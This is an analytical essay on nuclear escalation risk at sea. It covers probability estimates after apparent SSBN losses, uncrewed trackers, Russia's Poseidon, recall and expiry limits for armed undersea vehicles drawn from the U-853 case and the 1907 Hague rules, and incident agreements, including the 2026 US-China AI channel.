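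Cunningham and Fravel's *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), which draws on Chinese-language sources and interviews, found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. Chinese leaders would therefore hesitate to use even one nuclear weapon, and their operational doctrine plans only for retaliation. But the strategists are confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, while American officials are more inclined to believe that a limited nuclear war can be controlled. Cunningham and Fravel think this combination increases the risk of nuclear escalation. If the Chinese government did not expect a conventional war to endanger its SSBNs, it might be badly prepared to interpret the loss of two of them.

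### Four boats at sea

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly suspicion could grow. A state has four SSBNs at sea. In any week, each has a 2 per cent chance of showing signs of loss for harmless reasons, such as a radio fault or an unexplained explosion near its patrol area. If an enemy is conducting a campaign against them, the chance for each is 50 per cent. Before the week begins, the state thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a campaign.

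| Apparent losses | Chance without a campaign | Chance with a campaign | Probability of a campaign afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 37.5% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 25% | 99% |

As with the sonar alerts, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a campaign. An apparent loss multiplies them by 25 (50 ÷ 2), while each boat that seems fine roughly halves them (50 ÷ 98). If one of the four boats appears lost, the other three cancel most of its effect, and odds of 1 to 99 rise to about 3.3 to 99. If two appear lost, the odds rise to about 163 to 99.

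The second apparent loss might come days after the first, but during a crisis it would turn a campaign against the owner's submarines from a remote possibility into the most likely explanation. Harmless causes would produce two apparent losses in the same week about once in eight years, which is dangerous if it happens during a crisis. In a calm year, the owner might put the chance of a campaign at 1 in 100,000, and the two losses would raise it to only 0.16 per cent.

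The calculation also assumes that harmless causes affect each boat separately. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that week of a communications failure that, like a campaign, gives each boat a 50 per cent chance of appearing lost. Two apparent losses then raise the probability of a campaign to only about 15 per cent, because a failure is a much more likely explanation. An owner who overlooked the shared cause would estimate a probability four times too high. In Talmadge's scenario, the shared cause could be an American attack on the transmitters, which would explain the silence without any sinkings but do little to reassure Beijing.

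SSBNs on patrol normally listen without transmitting. Ordering all four to report would be the obvious way to check on them, but it could expose the survivors to the campaign their owner fears.

A country with a small fleet has fewer other submarines to check when one appears lost. Britain and France each normally keep one SSBN at sea. Using the same numbers, the apparent loss of the only submarine on patrol raises the probability of a campaign to 20 per cent, instead of 3 per cent. Moltz expected more countries to depend on such small forces, often operating from a single base.

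Between January and May 1968, four submarines disappeared, one each from Israel, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet submarine, K-129, was a diesel boat carrying three nuclear missiles. The Soviet navy searched the North Pacific for weeks without finding it. Some officers suspected that an American submarine had collided with it, but Moscow did not retaliate. This supports premise 4, but only for the loss of one boat from a large fleet when the superpowers were not fighting each other.

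### How uncrewed trackers could add to the pressure

Trailing every SSBN with a crewed submarine takes more submarines than most navies can spare. According to Stefanick, the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 but 50 by late 2022, and it needs them for many other tasks. Uncrewed trackers could be cheaper and stay at sea longer. In 2012 Moltz expected some autonomous tracking technology to be widely available within 20 years. The Pentagon's research agency has since built Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface ship originally meant to follow quiet diesel submarines.

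Suppose state A discovers one of state B's underwater vehicles following one of A's SSBNs during a crisis. The vehicle might be recording the submarine's sound, tracking it as a precaution, or waiting for an order to attack. A cannot tell whether the vehicle is armed. If A thinks such a discovery is eight times as likely during a campaign as otherwise, it raises its estimate of the probability of a campaign from 1 to about 7 per cent. One apparent loss in the four-boat example would then raise that estimate to 21 per cent.

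Suppose country B is using an uncrewed vehicle to track one of country A's nuclear missile submarines. A might destroy the tracker, and would be more willing to do so because nobody is aboard. B then loses contact with the submarine and may suspect that A destroyed the tracker so the submarine could launch its missiles. B sends more trackers, and A takes this as confirmation of a campaign against its submarines. Each step can take a day or more, and no machine has to react to another.

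B may be unable to stop this quickly even if it wants to. If its trackers listen for orders only every twelve hours, A could find one still following its submarine hours after B promised to withdraw them. If one of A's SSBNs goes missing, B might have the best evidence that it sank by accident, because B's tracker was close enough to hear what happened. But to share that evidence, B would have to admit that it had been following the submarine, and A would have little reason to believe the rest of its account.

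### Why lasting tracking is hard

Stefanick doubts that trackers could follow an SSBN for long. A lone tracker using passive sonar must outmanoeuvre its target to work out how far away it is. Over a long chase, it also needs greater speed and endurance than its target. But a battery that lasts 30 days at 3 knots would last less than four days at 6 knots, and SSBN patrols last for months. Several trackers could combine their bearings, but they would have to communicate, which could reveal them.

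The United States kept Soviet missile submarines (SSBNs) under lasting surveillance during the Cold War. Stefanick quotes a former Pacific Fleet commander who recalled that the navy "could do a body count" of Soviet SSBNs in port and at sea. American attack submarines were then much quieter than their targets. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

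Fixed sensors face similar limits. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between Japanese islands. The study estimated that, with one method of listening, a large American seabed array would detect a slow submarine at anywhere from 5 to 52 km. Covering the strait would take about 25 arrays at the shorter range and three at the longer one. Even with unlimited computing power, a tracking program can fail once there are too many false alarms.

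Stefanick thinks new technology will help the owners of SSBNs more than the hunters. An owner can place sensors, mines and uncrewed vehicles in its own bastions. An SSBN can also pass a friendly sensor so that the sensor detects anything following it, a practice Cold War analysts called "delousing". Russia has been developing the Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that can imitate a submarine and draw hunters away. Stefanick therefore expects SSBNs to remain reliable for retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

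If Stefanick is right, the 50 per cent figure in the four-boat example is much too high. If a campaign gave each boat only a 5 per cent weekly chance of appearing lost, two apparent losses would raise the probability of a campaign from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. An owner who trusts its submarines to stay hidden therefore has good reason to look for another explanation for the apparent losses.

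This is a strong reply to the fear that an enemy could destroy every SSBN in a disarming attack, but a weaker one to Posen, who argues that escalation can begin when two boats disappear and their owner fears for the rest. Stefanick also accepts that conventional operations near a bastion can unintentionally threaten SSBNs. Protecting a bastion may add to that danger by filling the waters around the SSBNs with sensors, mines and armed vehicles that foreign submarines may run into.

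### Confidence and the temptation to automate

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second strike, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI. Such risks include automating its warning of a nuclear attack or the decision to respond. A state that expects to be able to retaliate later can wait for better information.

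Horowitz shares some of Stefanick's doubts about tracking, and adds that watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese SSBNs use would take many sensors. But he warns that people tend to trust new technology too much before they have much experience with it. A navy might wrongly believe that its AI had found every enemy SSBN and take more risks in a crisis.

The argument about confidence is reassuring only for states that have it. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may find automation more tempting, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may reflect its weakness in conventional forces. Trackers could add to the danger even if they rarely worked, because a state that feared them might authorize its submarine commanders in advance to fire, or automate part of its response. A later crisis could then move much faster than the one that prompted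 the change. Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how states will use AI in this field, so the argument is a prediction. Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, roughly 20 metres long, that carries a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news site, cites an estimated range of about 10,000 km (5,400 nautical miles). Estimates of its speed vary widely. Travelling that far would take four and a half days at 50 knots and nine days at 25 knots. A land-based missile covers the same distance in about half an hour.

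Putin reported successful tests of Poseidon in autumn 2025, according to the Russian regional news site DV-ROSS (2026). Stefanick describes Belgorod, a large submarine that Russia designed to launch the weapon. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that a second carrier, Khabarovsk, first went to sea in August 2026 and began trials in the White Sea. Vesti says Khabarovsk can carry up to six Poseidons and mentions earlier remarks by Putin that work on the weapon would soon be finished, which suggests that Poseidon was not yet fully in service that summer.

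Poseidon may make Russian leaders less anxious about their other forces. It travels under water, so missile defences cannot stop it, and it does not have to arrive until after a war has begun. Horowitz notes that uncrewed nuclear vehicles could, in principle, make a second strike more reliable because they can stay at sea for very long periods. A government sure it could retaliate this way would have less reason to fire its missiles early for fear of losing them. But Belgorod and Khabarovsk are only two submarines, and an enemy would have a strong reason to follow both.

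The days between Poseidon's launch and arrival would be valuable if Russia could recall the weapon during that time. Lenta (2026), a Russian news site, described a Poseidon strike as impossible to cancel, but Russia has not published enough about the controls to confirm this. Recall would be difficult at great depth because seawater weakens radio signals. Russia has a transmitter for submarines that operates at 82 hertz, where the skin depth is about 28 metres. At a depth of 100 metres, the signal has about 1/1,400 of the power it had just below the surface, which a suitable receiver might still detect. At 1,000 metres, almost nothing remains. Poseidon could rise at set times to listen, but it would be easier to find near the surface, and it would continue towards its target between those times.

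Two governments might therefore agree to stop fighting on the second day and still face a nuclear explosion on the fifth. If Russia said it had recalled the weapon, the target state would have no obvious way to check. It could search, but a sonar contact might be a Poseidon, a decoy or an ordinary submarine. The government would have to decide whether to strike back without knowing which.

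## Whether the extra time can be used

Suppose an undersea incident gives two governments a day before they have to respond. According to premise 4, they will spend it checking what happened and holding back. They can do so only if they know about the incident, can find out more about it, and can stop their own vehicles in the meantime.

The first condition often holds for only one side. If a vehicle sinks on Sunday and its owner notices on Monday, when a report fails to arrive, the owner has lost a day. The side that sank it may have known all along and spent that day preparing.

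The second condition depends on reaching the evidence, which can take far longer than a day. When the Argentine submarine San Juan disappeared on 15 November 2017, distant hydrophones recorded a sound like an explosion about three hours after the submarine's last contact. Analysts took a week to identify and report the sound, and searchers took a year to find the wreck, some 900 metres down. A government can also stop looking too early. The American patrol boat PE-56 sank off Maine in April 1945, and the US Navy blamed a boiler explosion until 2001, when it accepted that the German submarine U-853 had torpedoed the boat.

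Although the third condition concerns a government's own forces and should be the easiest to meet, it may be the hardest under water because a vehicle out of contact keeps following its old orders. The same problem arose on a crewed submarine, U-853, less than two weeks after it sank PE-56.

### U-853 and the order to stop

At 3.14 pm on 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz, Germany's head of state since Hitler's suicide, radioed all U-boats to cease hostilities and return to base. The order was to take effect at 8 am Berlin time the next day, according to Military History Now's *The Hunt for U-853* (2020). Hoheisel and Huxmann (2000) quote the British official history's count of 45 boats in the Atlantic at the time. Many did not receive the message, and some that did disregarded it.

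At 5.40 pm local time on 5 May, about 15 hours after that deadline, U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship Black Point two miles off Rhode Island. Twelve of the ship's 46 crew died, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* (2020). American warships hunted the submarine through the night and sank it before dawn, killing all 55 men aboard.

Nobody knows whether the captain, Helmut Frömsdorf, had received the order. NOAA, the American ocean agency, leaves the question open in *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island's Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar*. Hamilton argues in *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol* that he probably had not. By 1945 U-boats stayed submerged for long periods, using snorkels, masts that drew in air for their diesel engines. German headquarters had warned in November 1944 that this was hard on their aerials. Reception also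 grew worse with depth.

Hamilton's strongest evidence comes from witnesses on a passing freighter. Soon after the attack, they saw U-853 surface and its crew bring out something yellow and inflatable, which the witnesses took for a raft. Hamilton thinks it was a balloon for lifting an aerial, and that Frömsdorf may have wanted to confirm the order. If so, he must already have heard part of it, though perhaps only after he fired. The argument is plausible but unproven, because the war diary was lost with the submarine.

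Other boats had similar trouble. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks U-881, which American forces sank on 6 May, had probably missed the order too. U-530 fired at ships near New York on 6 and 7 May but hit none. Boats that had stopped fighting were also in danger, because the Americans could not tell which ones they were. According to Hamilton, an American frigate was still hunting U-234 on 14 May because the submarine had not answered hourly radio calls to surrender.

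The sinking of the Black Point did not prolong the war, because Germany was days from surrender and had little left to fight with. If two states were in the first hours of a truce and each expected the other to cheat, the state attacked might treat a similar sinking as a breach.

Some of the German crews disregarded orders they had received, which an uncrewed vehicle presumably would not do. But a crew that misses an order may work out from other clues that something has changed. A vehicle would need programming to recognise those clues.

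### A vehicle that listens once a day

In a hypothetical case, an armed vehicle has orders to sink enemy warships in a patrol area. It comes up at 06.00 every day to listen for messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 06.00 | The vehicle hears no new orders and dives |
| 09.00 | The two governments agree to a ceasefire from noon |
| 09.30 | The owner broadcasts an order to stop |
| 12.00 | The ceasefire begins |
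| 20.00 | The vehicle detects a frigate and fires |
| 20.05 | The torpedo hits, and the frigate sends a distress call |
| 20.30 | The frigate's government accuses the owner of breaking the ceasefire |
| Tuesday, 06.00 | The vehicle hears the order to stop |

The vehicle stays armed for 18 hours after the ceasefire begins. At 4 knots it can travel 72 nautical miles (133 km) in that time. When the accusation arrives, the vehicle's owner knows less about the attack than the victim does. The owner can truthfully reply that it sent a stop order 11 hours earlier, but a government that had secretly told its vehicle to continue would give the same answer.

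The risk of such an attack is small for a single vehicle but serious for a fleet. The four-knot vehicle in the earlier search example needed 625 hours on average to find a target in open water, so its chance of finding one in 18 hours is about 3 per cent. If a navy had 20 such vehicles at sea, each in a separate area with one target, the chance that at least one would find a target would be 44 per cent.

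The vehicles may also miss the order on the first attempt. If each check succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 have the order is 12 per cent on Tuesday morning, 82 per cent on Wednesday and 98 per cent on Thursday. The governments could delay the ceasefire by three days, but the fighting would continue until then. They could also start it at once and keep their ships out of the vehicles' patrol areas until Thursday, but the owner would then have to reveal where those areas are.

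More frequent checks would help, but they make a vehicle easier to find because it spends more time near the surface. If each check takes 15 minutes, a vehicle that listens once a day spends 1 per cent of its time there, and one that listens every hour spends 25 per cent.

### Limits that work without a message

A navy can reduce its dependence on recall by limiting in advance what the vehicle may do. The simplest limit is an expiry time, after which the vehicle may no longer fire unless it has received a renewal. The vehicle needs only a working clock to apply this limit. A government that wants to stand down can stop sending renewals, and it knows when the last permission will lapse.

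Choosing the expiry time is difficult. With the same one-in-ten failure rate, a permission that lapses after one missed check would leave the vehicle disarmed by accident a tenth of the time. If it lapsed only after three missed checks, this would fall to a thousandth, but the vehicle could stay armed for up to three days after its last renewal. An enemy could also disarm the whole fleet by destroying the transmitter that sends the renewals. If the same transmitter serves missile submarines, as Talmadge fears in China's case, an expiry rule meant to limit escalation would give the enemy another reason to attack the transmitter.

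Limits on area and target are less vulnerable to this. A vehicle might have permission to fire only inside a set area, or only at submarines. But without satellite navigation, it has to estimate its position. If the error is 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, a vehicle moving at 4 knots will be about 5 nautical miles out after ten days, enough to put it on the wrong side of a maritime boundary. Limits on targets depend on how well the vehicle classifies what it detects, and an enemy who learns the limits can use them to avoid attack.

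A stricter rule would require the vehicle to ask for fresh permission whenever it found a target. A person would then make the decision with recent information. But the vehicle would have to transmit, which may expose it, and then wait for a reply. A ship at 10 knots can move 10 nautical miles in an hour, so the target may be gone by the time permission arrives. The rule suits a peacetime patrol, where losing a target matters little. In wartime, commanders would worry, as Admiral Lewin did about the Belgrano, that they might not get a second chance.

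Many aerial drones return to base when they lose contact with their operators. Undersea vehicles lose contact routinely, so they need a different trigger, such as two missed checks in a row. A vehicle 500 nautical miles from home would then take more than five days to return at 4 knots, and anyone who met it on the way would not know that it was withdrawing. It could instead settle on the seabed and shut down, but only where the water is shallow enough for its hull to survive, and a rival might find it there and take it apart. Sinking it permanently would prevent that, but a radio fault could then cause the loss of a vehicle worth millions.

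Navies do not usually publish such rules. In October 2026 an American carrier strike group became the first to deploy with an uncrewed surface vessel, but the US Navy did not disclose which vessel it was or what it carried. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what would happen to such craft if an enemy sank the ship controlling them. The answer would matter a good deal to a rival trying to interpret their behaviour.

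### The Hague rules of 1907

Lawyers had a version of this idea more than a century ago. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both sides laid mines, and some drifted and sank neutral ships long afterwards. Hague Convention VIII followed in 1907. Its first article, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines that do not become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them"
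- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target.

The one-hour limit for drifting mines starts when control is lost, much as a missed renewal would start it for an uncrewed vehicle. Taken literally, the rule would be very strict for a vehicle that listens once a day, since the vehicle would have to be harmless for about 23 hours in every 24. The convention is more lenient about moored mines. States undertake only to "do their utmost" to make these harmless within a limited time and, once nobody is watching the mines, to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. After the war each state must remove its own mines.

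The convention has large gaps. It applies only if every state in the war has joined it, and it lets states whose mines did not yet meet the standard convert them "as soon as possible". It covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern influence mines. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since its adoption but has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

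Its rule on torpedoes seems to cover those fired from uncrewed submarines as well as crewed ones. It has no provision for a vehicle that spends weeks looking for a target. But the basic principle carries over easily. Anyone who releases a weapon they will be unable to control should build in a point at which it stops being dangerous.

### Agreements for ships that can see each other

Expiry times guard against a vehicle acting on old orders, but governments also need ways to prevent dangerous encounters and discuss those that occur. The most commonly cited model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of near-collisions. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, and set up regular meetings between the two navies. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits it with making collisions and near-collisions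 rarer and less severe, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s.

The agreement addresses submarines mainly by requiring ships to signal when they are exercising with one. It does little to regulate how submerged submarines behave around each other. American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and again in 1993, while the agreement was in force.

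In 2014, navies around the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives crews standard signals and radio procedures, and advises them to keep a safe distance and avoid aiming weapons at one another. Like the 1972 agreement, it works best when each side can see the other and reach it by radio, which two submerged vehicles cannot do.

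Uncrewed craft fit poorly into either arrangement, even on the surface or in the air. In 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. Although CNAS notes that the 2014 code mentions uncrewed aircraft, it expects uncrewed surface ships to need new provisions.

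### Horowitz's proposal

Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. He and Scharre set out the fullest version in a 2021 paper for CNAS, Scharre's think tank, as an idea to examine rather than a finished policy. States would tell one another about autonomous systems they might send into disputed areas. Their armed forces would consult about incidents, possibly over a hotline, and the vehicles would follow agreed rules of behaviour, such as never firing first. States might also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas.

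Horowitz and Scharre find such rules attractive partly because a rival can check compliance without seeing any software. If a drone is supposed to keep its distance from foreign ships, everyone nearby can see whether it does. This argument is persuasive for surface drones, but under water the other side may have only a few minutes of faint sound to judge by.

The rule against firing first has a similar weakness. The crews in the Gulf of Tonkin mistook the noise of their own propellers for torpedoes. A vehicle that made the same mistake would fire at an opponent who had not attacked, and its log would record the shot as return fire, which the rule allows.

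CNAS draws a warning from the history of prize law, the old rules on capturing merchant ships, which required attackers to provide for the crew's safety. In the First World War, a submarine had to surface to comply, which made it easy to sink. The advantages of breaking the rules were too great, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule requiring uncrewed submarines to surface and identify themselves would probably be broken in wartime too.

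In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz himself expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and notes that it is hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, such measures sometimes looked likely to fail in a full-blown crisis. This weakness limits their value for premise 4, which concerns what leaders do after something has gone wrong. Still, officers who have met every year to discuss minor incidents may know whom to call when a serious one occurs.

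### What a navy gives away

All these schemes become more useful as states reveal more about their vehicles, but a submarine's main protection is that nobody knows where it is. In the earlier search example, narrowing the area from 10,000 square nautical miles to 100 cut the average search from 26 days to about six hours, so a precise location would help a rival a great deal.

The owner therefore gives up little by issuing a vague notice, but the notice doesn't help the other side much either. A frigate captain with a contact off the bow learns little about it from hearing that a rival's vehicles are active in an area nearly the size of Taiwan.

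Even a vague notice can reveal more than a vehicle's position, such as which cable or base the owner is watching or how far its vehicles can travel. If some of the vehicles escort missile submarines, a notice could lead a rival to the submarines. In disputed waters, giving notice also means admitting that the vehicle was there. Allied navies can assign their submarines separate areas to prevent collisions because they trust one another with that information. Horowitz also worries that talking about accidents might help a rival make its own systems more reliable and so more effective.

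CNAS recommends concentrating on things that each side can verify, such as where a craft is, how it moves, what lights it shows and, sometimes, whether it is armed. It considers other things too hard to verify, including whether a craft is under remote control, what its rules for using force are and which state owns it. For undersea vehicles, most of the things in the first group are also too hard to verify because the craft is underwater.

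Governments could instead agree to say, after an incident, whether the vehicle was theirs, whether it was armed, and when it will next be able to receive an order. With the last answer, the victim's government in the timeline above could have waited until Tuesday morning to see whether the attacks stopped. But the owner would be telling an enemy when its vehicle comes up to listen, which is when it is easiest to find.

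### The channel announced in September 2026

The United States and China announced a new way to ask such questions on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same words, but with the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

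It is unclear whether an incident involving an uncrewed submarine would count as an AI incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving American or Chinese models, which sounds more like a system escaping its developer's control than a torpedo attack in the South China Sea. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

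If officials did use it for undersea incidents, it could shorten the time between an event and the first conversation about it, but neither government could learn from it what its own vehicle had done since the vehicle's last report. The other side might also not answer. CNAS observed in 2024 that China seemed to treat military links with the United States as a reward for less hostile behaviour, although they are most useful when relations are bad. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should make a habit of talking before they need to.

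### Easier to stop, easier to set off

Better undersea communication would solve much of the recall problem. With the relay buoys described earlier, an order to stop could reach a vehicle in under a minute, which would eliminate the 18 dangerous hours in the timeline. But the same link could also carry reports of a target, which would couple the vehicles more tightly.

A link that delivered messages once an hour may be a useful compromise. It would cut the longest wait for recall from 24 hours to one, and a stop order that arrives an hour late is still worth obeying. News of a target goes out of date faster, since an hour after a sighting, a ship capable of 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square nautical miles. Hourly messages would therefore allow recall while still leaving the vehicles too poorly informed to join most of one another's fights. The drawback, again, is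 that the vehicles would have to spend more time near the surface or depend on relays that an enemy can destroy.

With a faster link, the separation has to come from the software. A navy could let any message from the network take away a vehicle's permission to fire, but let only a person grant it. This would slow the start of an attack without delaying an order to stop. But a rival could not inspect that rule, and the owner could change it with a single update. A navy that was losing ships while its vehicles waited for permission would be under heavy pressure to make that change.
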